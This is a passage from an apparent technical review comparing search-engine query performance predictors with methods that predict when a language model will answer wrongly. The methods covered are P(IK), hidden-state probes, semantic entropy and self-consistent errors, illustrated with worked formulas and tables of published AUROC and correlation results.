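The strongest features, whether a question is answerable and whether it is specific enough, are also the least linguistic. Both are judgments about the question's content, and a language model made them. So these two results partly show that one language model can spot questions that another will get wrong.

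Some of the other effects may come from mixing different kinds of task. Over the whole set, longer questions were less risky (odds ratio 0.81). But risk rose with length among open-ended questions and stayed flat among questions whose answer was in a supplied passage. Watson and colleagues checked that the main features had effects in the same direction when they left out one dataset at a time. However, they tested only one model, and the individual correlations are no higher than those of Hauff's better word-count predictors.

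### Asking the model whether it can answer

A more direct approach is to get the prediction from the model that will answer the question. The early landmark is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues. They added an extra output to a language model and trained it to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and used the numbers of right and wrong answers as labels. The same paper introduced P(True), in which the model assesses a particular answer.

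P(IK) worked well on questions like those in the training set. It partly generalized to other tasks, but it was poorly calibrated on them. It also rose when a relevant document or a hint preceded the question, as it should if it reflects what the model can do with the material it has.

Chen and colleagues wanted something similar without any training. Their method, Internal Confidence, builds on their yes-or-no question about whether the model can answer, where P(Yes) is the probability of "Yes".

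A language model processes text in layers, and at every layer it holds a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token. Normally the model turns only the last layer into word probabilities. Chen and colleagues apply the same final step to the earlier layers too, and so obtain a P(Yes) for each combination of layer and token. They then average these values, first over the layers and then over the tokens, giving the most weight to the last layer and the last token. A position *d* steps from the end gets a weight proportional to

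exp(−α*d*²), with α = 1 by default

The last layer gets about 72% of the weight, the one before it 27%, and all the others together just over 1%. The token weights fall off in the same way, so about 97% of the final score comes from the four values at the last two layers of the last two tokens. In practice, the method is a small correction to the plain P(Yes). The correction raised the average AUROC from 0.609 to 0.671 for Qwen2.5 14B and from 0.555 to 0.642 for Llama 3.1 8B, but made no difference for Phi-3-mini.

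The tests used trivia questions, school science questions and school mathematics problems, 25,000 in all. An automatic measure of word overlap decided whether the short factual answers were right, and another language model checked the mathematics, including the working. The AUROCs for Internal Confidence were:

| Model | Trivia | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 0.647 | 0.607 | 0.539 |
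| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.687 | 0.581 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.668 |
| Qwen2.5, best method that uses the answer | 0.781 | 0.715 | 0.685 |

On tau's scale, these scores range from 0.08 to 0.44, which is roughly where the word-count predictors are in search.

Chen and colleagues compared Internal Confidence with eight answer-level methods on Qwen2.5. Seven of the eight did better than Internal Confidence on trivia and science, but only one did on mathematics. The text of the paper nevertheless describes Internal Confidence as the best method on mathematics. Internal Confidence is much faster, taking 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per question, against 2.5 to 181 seconds for the others. Most of that difference is the time it takes to write one or more answers. A system that is going to answer anyway needs some of that time whichever predictor it uses, so the time saved comes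 mainly from the questions it does not attempt.

The method has a more serious weakness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Plain P(Yes) had AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.43, worse than guessing, so the three models tended to be more confident on the questions they got wrong. Internal Confidence reached 0.56 to 0.63, but only after the researchers used 100 labelled questions to find a better layer to centre it on. When a model is confident in a misconception it has learned, asking it whether it can answer won't reveal the error.

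### Reading the model's internal state

Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's hidden states instead of asking the model a question and interpreting its answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a very simple probe. They recorded the model's hidden state at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and averaged the hidden states separately for the questions it got right and wrong. The probe scores a new question by how far its hidden state lies along the direction from one average to the other.

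They trained the probe on trivia and tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text, made by a separate OpenAI model. This classifier had no access to the internals of the model it was predicting.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Confidence stated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
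| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. This suggests that a good deal of what makes a trivia question hard is visible in the question itself, which fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that different models tend to struggle with the same subjects. On new kinds of factual question, the probe was clearly better, which is much stronger evidence that the hidden states contain something about the particular model's knowledge.

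This kind of predictor needs to be tested on new data, because a hidden state has thousands of numbers, and a predictor with enough inputs can fit any data it is trained on. Hauff showed this in 2010 by combining 75 random predictors. The combination reached a Pearson correlation above 0.9 with the average precision of the queries it had been fitted to.

Probes trained on mathematics problems predicted success on other mathematics problems reasonably well, but the direction learned from trivia was useless there. Models seem to represent knowing a fact differently from being able to carry out a calculation. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that when a model replied "I don't know", the question usually scored low on the direction, below questions the model tried and got wrong. The probe may therefore be detecting much the same thing that makes a model decline to answer.

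Their probe learned from a single answer to each question, marked right or wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, argue that a probe should instead learn how often the model gets the question wrong. If the model is wrong seven times out of ten, the target should be 0.7 rather than a 0 or 1 based on one attempt. They sampled ten answers per question and trained on the share of errors, which they call a soft target. Kadavath and colleagues had done something similar with their 30 samples.

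Their other change is to weight the question's tokens. An ordinary linear probe in their tests averages the hidden states of all the tokens equally. Their probe learns to weight each token based on its hidden state, so that a decisive name can count for more than "the" or "which". It then predicts the probability of error from the weighted average.

The tests covered five models of up to 9 billion parameters and three sets of questions. Averaged over the models, the learned weights with ordinary labels had AUROCs of 0.749, 0.708 and 0.622 on the three sets, and soft targets raised them to 0.780, 0.729 and 0.650. The plain linear probe averaged between 0.58 and 0.63. Asking the models for their confidence gave 0.48 to 0.61, and question length was hardly better than chance. Two of the five models have identical scores on the third set with both kinds of label, which is odd for probes trained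 separately, so the gain on that set is less certain.

All these probes need access to a model's hidden states, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to outside users. The companies themselves could use the probes. The published tests are on open models that are much smaller and older than the best ones available now.

### Whether it helps to wait for the answer

Miftakhova and Zaytsev ran answer-level methods on the same models, so their results allow a direct comparison. The last column takes the best method for each model:

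| Question set | Before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (short answers) | 0.780 | 0.826 |
| Natural Questions (search queries from real users) | 0.729 | 0.734 |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.650 | 0.715 |

Waiting until the end of the answer to predict failure improved predictions on average, but very little on Natural Questions. It helped most when the model had to combine several facts, since more can go wrong while it answers.

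In Kale's (2026) *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, each model estimated the probability that it would answer correctly, then answered, then estimated the probability that its answer was right. For two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.61 before answering to 0.77 after. For five open models it rose only from 0.59 to 0.62. The second estimate was better in nearly every comparison. One exception was logic questions, where the commercial models' first estimate had the higher AUROC.

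Probes on the open models showed the same pattern. They also did better than the models' stated confidence, both before and after the answer.

| Subject | Probe before answering | Distilled probe, before answering | Probe after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Randomness in the models' answers can't explain this gap, because Kale always had the models take the most probable next token, so the question completely determined each model's answer. A simple probe still couldn't predict that answer from the question, and reading the finished answer removed the need to predict it.

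The middle column shows an attempt to get some of the benefit of probing after the answer without waiting for it. Kale first trained a probe on the states after answering, then trained a second probe to reproduce the first one's estimates from the states before answering. Only the second probe runs in use, which avoids the 2.3 to 2.5 times higher overhead of answering first. On these averages, it closed between half and three quarters of the gap between probing before and after answering.

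The second probe has no more information about a new question than an ordinary probe has, so the improvement must come from better training targets. An estimate of 0.7 from a probe with access to the answer is a more informative target than a label of "right" or "wrong". Soft targets probably help for the same reason, and the two methods would be worth trying together.

Kale reports that the method works with as few as 25 training examples, but the comparison favours the method because the second probe was distilled from a first probe already trained on the full set of labelled answers. A probe trained with only 25 labels would not have that information. The distilled probes transferred to other datasets in the same subject but did much worse across subjects, for instance from facts to mathematics, which is consistent with the earlier failure of the trivia probe.

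### How often a fact occurs in the training data

Search predictors rely on statistics of the document collection. The closest equivalent for a language model is its training text, so the natural predictor to try is how often a fact occurs there.

A rare word in a question is a good sign for a search engine but should be a bad sign for a language model. In search, the word narrows the results to a few documents, and one relevant document may be enough. A language model can't look anything up in its training data. It has to have learned the fact, and it probably hasn't retained one that appeared only once or twice.

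Kandpal and colleagues confirmed this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from about 25% on questions with ten such documents to over 55% on questions with 10,000. But this count is better for explaining failures than for predicting them, because you need to know the answer to count the documents that mention it.

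A usable predictor has to work from the question alone. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) used the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Models did worse on obscure subjects, and the paper used popularity to decide when to fetch documents. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina et al., 2025) extended this idea by testing 27 features that don't require running the language model, including the popularity and frequency of the things a question mentions. These features were about as good for deciding when to search as methods based on the model's own uncertainty, which need more computation.

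Word frequency is a poor guide to how often a fact appears in text. A question about an obscure politician's birth year can consist entirely of ordinary words and ordinary name parts. Chen and colleagues came close to testing word frequency as a predictor, with a comparison method that is almost MaxIDF with the sign reversed. MaxIDF is the negative logarithm of the share of documents containing the query's rarest word. Their method uses the most surprising token in the question, measured as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token after the preceding words, and treats higher surprise as a sign that the model will fail. Across three models and six sets of questions, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57, where 0.50 is chance.

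A search engine has exact term counts for its own collection. The training data for most leading language models is secret, so outsiders have to use counts from Wikipedia or another public text collection. Those counts are the same for every model, so they can't show that one model has learned a fact that another has missed.

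## Predicting from agreement among the outputs: the clarity score and semantic entropy

Once a search engine has returned its results, a predictor can check whether the documents are all about the same subject. Search researchers built the clarity score on this idea. Language model researchers later built semantic entropy on a similar one, comparing the answers a model gives when asked the same question several times.

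### How the clarity score works

Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft (2002), in *Predicting Query Performance*, give the example of someone who searches a collection of 1988 Associated Press articles for "World Cup", hoping to read about soccer. Most of the articles that use those words frequently are about World Cup chess tournaments. The results will be mostly about chess, with some about soccer, and the searcher could not have foreseen this without knowing the collection. The clarity score detects such mixtures from the words in the retrieved documents.

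The calculation starts by giving every word *w* a probability in each document *D*:

P(w|D) = 0.6 × (share of the words in D that are w) + 0.4 × (share of the words in the whole collection that are w)

The second part leaves a small probability for words that the document doesn't contain.

The next step is to measure how well each document explains the query by multiplying its probabilities for the query words. For "lead poisoning", a medical article might have a probability of 0.02 for "lead" and 0.03 for "poisoning", for a product of 0.0006. An article about who will lead the water company might have 0.04 and 0.001, for a product of 0.00004. If these were the only two documents, dividing each product by the sum of both would give the medical article a weight of 94% and the other article 6%.

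Averaging the documents' word probabilities with these weights gives P(w|Q), the typical language of the documents that fit the query. Cronen-Townsend and colleagues used up to 500 documents for each query. The last step compares this distribution with that of the whole collection, using a measure called relative entropy:

clarity = Σ P(w|Q) × log₂(P(w|Q) ÷ P(w|collection))

The sum runs over every word in the collection. Here is a toy collection with only four different words:

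| Word | Share in the collection | Share in the query's documents | Contribution to clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.250 |
| company | 0.250 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| water | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| poisoning | 0.125 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

The clarity score is 0.625 bits, and nearly all of it comes from one word that is much more common in these documents than elsewhere. If all four words appeared in these documents in the same proportions as in the collection, the score would be zero.

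Cronen-Townsend and colleagues compared two real queries written for the same information need. One asked for predictions of changes in the prime lending rate and scored 2.85 bits. The word "bank" contributed the most to that score, 0.416, because it is common in the documents that fit the query, though it isn't in the query itself. The other query was "What adjustments should be made once federal action occurs?" and scored 0.37 bits. Its largest contributor, "adjust", added 0.015, and its top six words included "Hyundai".

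Adding words to a query can raise or lower its clarity score. *Precision prediction based on ranked list coherence* (Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft, 2006) reports scores of 1.00 for the query "model" and 2.23 for "fashion model photographer". But "fashion model railroad", which mixes two meanings of "model", scores only 1.04.

### Clarity against word counts

The 2002 paper measured Spearman's correlation with AP, which is the Pearson correlation calculated on ranks. It tends to be higher than Kendall's tau on the same data, and a Spearman correlation of 0.5 typically goes with a tau of about 0.35. The comparison with average IDF, which needs no search, was:

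| Test set | Queries | Clarity | Average IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 1988–89 | 100 | 0.368 | 0.409 |
| TREC-4 | 50 | 0.490 | 0.298 |
| TREC-5 | 50 | 0.459 | 0.289 |
| TREC-7 | 50 | 0.577 | 0.467 |
| TREC-8 | 50 | 0.494 | 0.474 |

Clarity was better on four of the five sets, though only barely on TREC-8. On tau's scale its correlations would be roughly 0.25 to 0.41, which overlaps with what Hauff later measured for the best word-count predictors on news. Using the retrieved documents therefore helped, but less than one might expect when a predictor can draw on 500 of them.

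By 2006 Cronen-Townsend and colleagues had raised the correlations on TREC collections to between 0.46 and 0.64, mainly by changing how heavily each step weighted the collection's word frequencies. They chose the new settings using correlations on the same collections, so part of the gain may not carry over to new ones.

### Coherent results about the wrong subject

One of the 2002 topics was the long-term financial health of MCI, a telecommunications company. One query for it was "Multiport Communications Interface", apparently produced by a program that expanded the acronym wrongly. This query ranked high on clarity because it is specific and fits a coherent set of documents, but none of those documents was about the company, and the query's AP was zero. The queries "Future of MCI" and "MCI's profit" ranked low on clarity but high on AP.

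Cronen-Townsend and colleagues argue that the method is not at fault, since the query is clear but for a different information need. That is a fair description of what clarity measures. But AP depends on the searcher's actual need, so the prediction was still wrong, and the searcher badly needed a warning.

Their 2006 paper describes the problem more generally. If the documents in a list use similar language, then probably either many of them are relevant or none are. Cronen-Townsend and colleagues expect many to be relevant, because the query produced the list. This assumes that the query expresses the user's need well, which is part of what a predictor is supposed to test.

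Ordinary queries can fail this way too. "Postmenopausal estrogen Britain", the title of a TREC-7 topic, had one of the highest clarity scores among 100 queries but an AP near zero, possibly because the results were consistently about estrogen and ignored Britain. That would match the most common failure in the 2003 workshop, in which all the systems stressed one part of a topic and missed another.

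### Where clarity worked less well

Clarity was much less reliable on the web. In *Query Performance Prediction in Web Search Environments*, Zhou and Croft (2007) tested it on US government web pages. Its Pearson correlation with AP was 0.333 on one set of 100 queries and 0.076 on another set of 50, compared with 0.464 on news. These were the best results they got after trying different settings. *Query Difficulty for Digital Libraries* (Hauff, 2009) reports the same pattern for other predictors that had done well on news.

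Zhou and Croft attribute the 0.076 to better search results. Clarity usually needs 500 or more documents, and when most queries retrieve good results, their lists become similarly coherent at that depth. Hummel, Shtok and colleagues (2012), in *Clarity re-visited*, add that clarity partly measures the diversity of the result list as well as its distance from the collection, which helps explain clarity's poor performance on large web collections. Hauff's improved version ignores very common words and chooses the number of documents separately for each query. It beat the original and the other methods she compared on all but one set of queries.

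Agreement is also a weak predictor when only one document is right. For queries meant to find a particular web page, Zhou and Croft found correlations of 0.150 and 0.112. In 2006 Cronen-Townsend and colleagues applied clarity to short passages retrieved for factual questions in TREC's question-answering tests, hoping that a system could use it to decide when not to answer. The correlations were 0.148 to 0.225, too low for that purpose, even though they had tuned the settings on the test data.

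A high correlation with AP wouldn't guarantee that clarity predicts how well people do, either. Turpin and Hersh calculated clarity for the queries that people had typed in TREC's interactive experiments and found no correlation with those people's success on the search tasks. People's later queries were slightly clearer than their first ones, whether or not they were experienced searchers. The lack of correlation may reflect the limits of AP as much as those of clarity, because other experiments had already found that higher precision doesn't necessarily help people complete their tasks.

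### How semantic entropy works

Shared vocabulary is a poor test of whether two short answers agree. "It opened in 1932" and "It opened in 1923" disagree but share every word except the year, while "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" agree but share only one word. Semantic entropy compares meanings instead. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) brought the method to a wide audience, building on a 2023 paper by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar.

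The method has the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second, smaller model then checks pairs of answers for entailment, which means that if one is true the other must be true as well. Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where the sum is over the groups. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for the capital of Australia:

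| Meaning of the answer | Samples | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The entropy is 0.802. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and ln 10, or 2.303, if all ten differed in meaning. Dividing by that maximum gives 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting the answers is a simpler version of the original method, which also uses the probability the model assigned to each sampled wording.

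Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, not how likely the most common one is to be right. If the ten answers had split evenly between Canberra and Sydney, the entropy would have been 0.693 instead of 0.802. The even split would look safer, even though each answer would have come from only five samples, compared with seven for the most common answer before.

High entropy can also be a false alarm. "Who won the World Cup in 2019?" has at least three correct answers, for cricket, rugby and women's football, and a model that alternates between them will look uncertain. The clarity score detects the same ambiguity in the query "World Cup". The best response is to ask which sport the person means, but semantic entropy can't show when to ask because it can't identify the cause of a failure, as *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out.

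### What the tests found

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only a subset of hallucinations, which they call confabulations. These are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so the model might give a different one if asked again. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the 2024 results showed semantic entropy detecting errors better than confidence measures based on individual tokens, in both short and long answers. Declining to answer the high-entropy questions also raised accuracy on the rest.

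The method also worked in later tests on other models. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) measured AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.88 for four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, answering trivia questions. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) used the simpler counting version to decide which school mathematics problems a small model should pass to a larger one. The counting version detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. On tau's scale, these results range from about 0.50 to 0.77, well above clarity's, though separating right answers from wrong ones is probably easier than ordering queries by AP.

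Pishehvar and colleagues also checked whether semantic entropy measured anything beyond the difficulty of the question. It had seemed to work just as well on a set of artificial arithmetic problems, but multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations predicted errors equally well there without running any model. On the school problems, semantic entropy predicted errors much better than a comparable measure of difficulty, the number of calculation steps in the reference solution. Comparing against question difficulty is a good control for any predictor that uses the output, because difficulty that is visible in the question can be detected without generating ten answers.

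The method's main practical drawback is that a system using it for routing has to generate all ten answers for every question, including the ones the small model gets right. If one answer from the larger model costs twelve times as much as one from the small model, routing is cheaper than always using the larger model only if it sends fewer than one question in six there. In the mathematics test, the larger model was about twelve times the size of the small one.

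Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid most of this computation by predicting from a model's hidden states whether its semantic entropy would be high or low. Training them requires sampled answers, but no one has to mark the answers right or wrong, and once trained they need no sampling. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as keeping the quality of the original method with less computation. But because they learn to predict disagreement, even a perfect probe would miss the errors that semantic entropy misses.

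Long answers need a different calculation, because two long answers rarely mean exactly the same thing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) takes one claim at a time and sorts 25 other samples by whether they support it, contradict it or do neither. The score is the entropy over those three groups. A claim that all 25 samples contradict therefore has an entropy of zero, the same as a claim that all 25 support, so a system using this score would also have to check which group the samples are in.

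### When every sample is wrong

Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. If a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia, its entropy is zero whether it answers "Canberra" every time or "Sydney" every time. Any other measure of agreement would also give the two cases the same score, even with a thousand samples, because the calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

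The MCI query failed for the same reason. Agreement is strong evidence when the sources make their mistakes independently. But one query selected all the documents in a result list, and one model generated all the samples. If the query is about the wrong subject or the model has learned something false, every output can share the error.

Zero entropy is still informative on average, since a model that always gives the same answer is usually more likely to be right than one that keeps changing it. But agreement can't separate the right unanimous answers from the wrong ones, and these are the answers a system would be most likely to accept.

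Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these cases directly. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same thing as that answer. They then tested how well different methods could separate self-consistent errors from correct answers, and did the same for errors that varied between samples. The tests used four open models and two sets of questions, on trivia and science. The average AUROCs were:

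| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's own assessment of its answer, P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on hidden states, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same probe combined with a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The 0.46 for semantic entropy follows almost directly from Tan and colleagues' choice of errors on which the samples agreed. Nearly all of those errors have minimal entropy, while some of the correct answers don't. The other rows are more informative. The probe used the model's hidden states and was trained on answers marked right or wrong, but still did much worse on self-consistent errors. A model's internal state seems to be somewhat similar whether it has learned a fact or firmly learned something false.

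### How common consistent errors are

Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So agreement among samples could detect a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

The count depends on the definition. Requiring all 15 samples to agree is strict, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time would produce 15 matching samples in fewer than half of all attempts. But the researchers sampled with fairly little randomness, which makes answers more consistent.

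Phillips and colleagues tested semantic entropy, its probe version and a measure based on token probabilities in a system that declines its riskiest questions. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, none of the three could bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system declined nearly everything. The problem was more severe in some models than in others. It was clearest on trivia with Qwen3 4B, where a large group of answers, both right and wrong, had almost zero entropy.

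All these models are small or old compared with today's best models, which may have different rates of consistent error. Better models make fewer mistakes, but that alone doesn't make the remaining ones easier to detect by sampling.

### Adding information from outside the samples

The proposed remedies add information that the samples don't contain. Phillips and colleagues added a question-only probe like those described earlier. Because it learns from answers marked right or wrong, it has some information about truth as well as agreement. On trivia, the probe beat semantic entropy for Qwen3 4B (AUROC 0.888 against 0.844), tied with it for Gemma 3 4B, and did worse for Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B.

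The two scores were only moderately correlated, and combining them generally improved both the ranking of answers and the system's ability to meet a target error rate. The clearest exception was on the hardest set of medical questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet the target. Both the probe and the rule that combines the scores need labelled examples, probably ones that resemble the questions the system will face.

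Tan and colleagues used a second model to check the first model's answers. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Two models can be weak on the same subject, as Blandfort and Pawar found, and still give different wrong answers. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer without having to write its own, and a probe on its hidden states estimates whether the first model's answer is right.

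Much of the benefit may come from the second model's greater knowledge. On science questions answered by Qwen2.5 7B, that model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.836 or 0.845, depending on the model, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best combination didn't use the first model's hidden states at all. The small improvement from the 3-billion-parameter models is better evidence that adding a second model helps in itself. A system already running the strongest available model can't get the larger improvement by adding another.

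Search researchers had also compared systems. Hauff describes a predictor by Aslam and Pavlu that treats a query as difficult if different ranking methods return different documents. This predictor could still fail on the MCI query, because ranking methods that match words might all return the same documents about communications hardware.

### Whether semantic entropy needs a background

Clarity compares the retrieved documents with the whole collection, while plain semantic entropy compares the samples only with one another. In *Quantifying Query Ambiguity*, Cronen-Townsend and Croft (2002) considered using the entropy of the query's word distribution alone, but rejected it because generic words made large contributions that varied from query to query. Comparing with the collection removes most of that effect. Zhou and Croft also added a background distribution to their own entropy measure,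 because without it the values were not comparable across queries.

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which already removes differences in wording, so it has less need of a background to remove them. Methods that compare the words of sampled answers are closer to clarity. *SelfCheck-Eval* builds a word distribution from several sampled answers, much as clarity does from documents, and measures how improbable the words of the tested answer are. It smooths the distribution by adding one to every word count, whereas clarity uses the word frequencies of the collection. Common words such as "the" are probable in almost any set of answers, so comparing the distribution with ordinary text might make the score more sensitive to content.

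Language model researchers have used background distributions to choose answers. In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), Holtzman and colleagues divide the probability of each answer option, given the question, by its probability given only a generic prompt for that kind of task. This lowers the score of options to which the model assigns high probability whatever the question is. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao and colleagues estimate a model's bias towards particular answers by replacing the input with a content-free one, such as "N/A", and then correct the bias.

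The same correction could catch some consistent errors. Suppose a model answers "London" in all ten samples when asked where an obscure poet was born, and 80% of its answers are still "London" when the poet's name is replaced with a range of invented names. The relative entropy of the original answers against this background is log₂(1 ÷ 0.8), or only 0.32 bits, which suggests that "London" is the model's default guess. If the model had answered "Hull" ten times, and "Hull" made up 1% of the background, the relative entropy would be 6.6 bits, although semantic entropy is zero in both cases.

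This test would also cast doubt on correct answers that are common, since many poets were born in London. And it would miss a false fact the model had learned about one poet, because that answer would stand out from the background just as a true one does.

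## Predicting from the system's own scores: retrieval scores and token probabilities

Checking whether outputs agree requires many documents or many sampled answers, but a predictor can use a system's own scores with almost no further computation. A search system scores documents so that it can rank them, and a language model gives each possible next token a probability so that it can choose one. The meaning of these numbers depends on how the system works, so they may not measure confidence. Some predictors that relied on them stopped working when the system changed.

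### WIG and NQC

Search researchers have two standard predictors of this kind. Weighted information gain (WIG) measures how high the top documents' scores are, and normalized query commitment (NQC) measures how much those scores vary. Both use a collection score, the score the system would give the whole collection if it were a single long document.

The average score of the top documents ought to reflect their quality, but Zhou (2007), in *Retrieval Performance Prediction and Document Quality*, pointed out that such averages aren't comparable across queries. WIG therefore subtracts the collection score, which stands for the quality of a randomly ordered list. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, describe the collection as in effect an irrelevant document. For a query of *n* words, a simplified version is:

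WIG = (average of the top k scores − collection score) ÷ √n

Zhou's full version also gives credit for phrases and for query words that occur near each other. NQC uses the standard deviation of the scores:

NQC = standard deviation of the top k scores ÷ collection score

Here are three queries with *k* = 5:

| Query | Top five scores | Collection score | Average | Standard deviation | WIG | NQC |
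|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (two words) | 14, 11, 9, 8, 8 | 5 | 10 | 2.28 | 3.54 | 0.46 |
| B (two words) | 10.4, 10.2, 10, 9.8, 9.6 | 5 | 10 | 0.28 | 3.54 | 0.06 |
| C (query A with each word typed twice) | 28, 22, 18, 16, 16 | 10 | 20 | 4.56 | 5.00 | 0.46 |

Queries A and B have the same average and therefore the same WIG, but A has a much higher NQC because its best documents score well above the rest. Query C shows why NQC divides by the collection score. Many word-matching systems add up a score for each query word, so typing every word twice doubles all the scores without changing the order of the documents. The standard deviation doubles too, although the results are no better, but the collection score also doubles, so NQC stays the same. WIG rises from 3.54 to 5.00, because dividing by the square root of the query's length only partly removes the effect. According to *On Coherence-based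 Predictors for Dense Query Performance Prediction* (2023), the top score also depends on query length, so researchers seldom use it without normalizing it.

Shtok, Kurland and colleagues (2012) gave the reasoning behind NQC in *Predicting query performance by query-drift estimation*. They treat a wide spread of scores as a sign of little query drift, meaning that the list contains few documents about subjects unrelated to the query. Suppose someone searches for "lead pipes water". If a few documents use all three words often, they will score far above the rest and are probably relevant. If the collection contains nothing about lead pipes, the top documents will each match one or two of the words about equally well, so their scores will be close together.

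This can go wrong because a hundred equally good documents would also have similar scores. Shtok and colleagues also made the argument only for systems that compare queries and documents by surface similarities such as shared words, and many newer search systems don't work that way.

### Neural retrievers

A neural retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into lists of numbers, and scores a document by how similar its numbers are to the query's. It can match "old plumbing" with "lead pipes", though the phrases share no words. Dense retrievers typically use one list for each text. ColBERT keeps a separate list for every word and compares the texts word by word. SPLADE uses the network to weight the words in a text and add related ones, so it is partly a word-matching system.

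Faggioli, Formal and colleagues (2023), in *On the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction for Neural IR*, tested 19 predictors on seven word-matching systems and seven neural ones. All the neural systems used BERT, a Google language model from 2018. One test set was the news collection from the 2004 Robust track, and the other had short web passages. The researchers measured success with nDCG@10, which scores the first ten results from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. The average Pearson correlations between prediction and success were:

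| Test set | Type of predictor | Word-matching systems | Neural systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (249 topics) | Pre-retrieval | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| News | Post-retrieval | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Web passages (43 topics) | Pre-retrieval | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Web passages | Post-retrieval | 0.51 | 0.20 |

Word counts were almost useless for predicting how well the neural systems would do. Post-retrieval predictors, including WIG and NQC, lost little of their correlation on news but more than half of it on web passages. On the web passages, for example, NQC's correlation was 0.62 with BM25, the most widely used word-matching system, and between 0.03 and 0.32 with the neural systems. The paper's abstract reports a loss of up to 10%, but that figure appears to refer to a rank-based error measure.

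Faggioli and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference between the test sets. The neural systems were trained on questions and passages like those in the web test, so they could rely on meaning there. They were not trained on the news collection and probably relied more on shared words. This is plausible, but the test sets also differ in document length and query style. With only 43 topics, a single correlation below about 0.30 could easily be due to chance, and the averages all depend on those same topics.

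Some individual results were much worse than the averages. With a basic dense retriever on the news topics, NQC had a correlation of −0.25 and the clarity score −0.32, so higher predictions went with worse results. WIG's correlation was 0.63. This retriever was also the worst of all the systems at finding relevant news articles. On news, the post-retrieval predictors did best with ColBERT, then SPLADE, and worst with the dense retrievers, roughly in order of how much each system depends on individual words.

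The researchers also selected the quarter of news topics on which neural and word-matching systems differed most. On these topics, predictions for neural systems were even worse relative to those for word-matching systems than on the full set. A predictor would be especially useful here, because a search engine with both kinds of system gains most from choosing the right one when their results differ.

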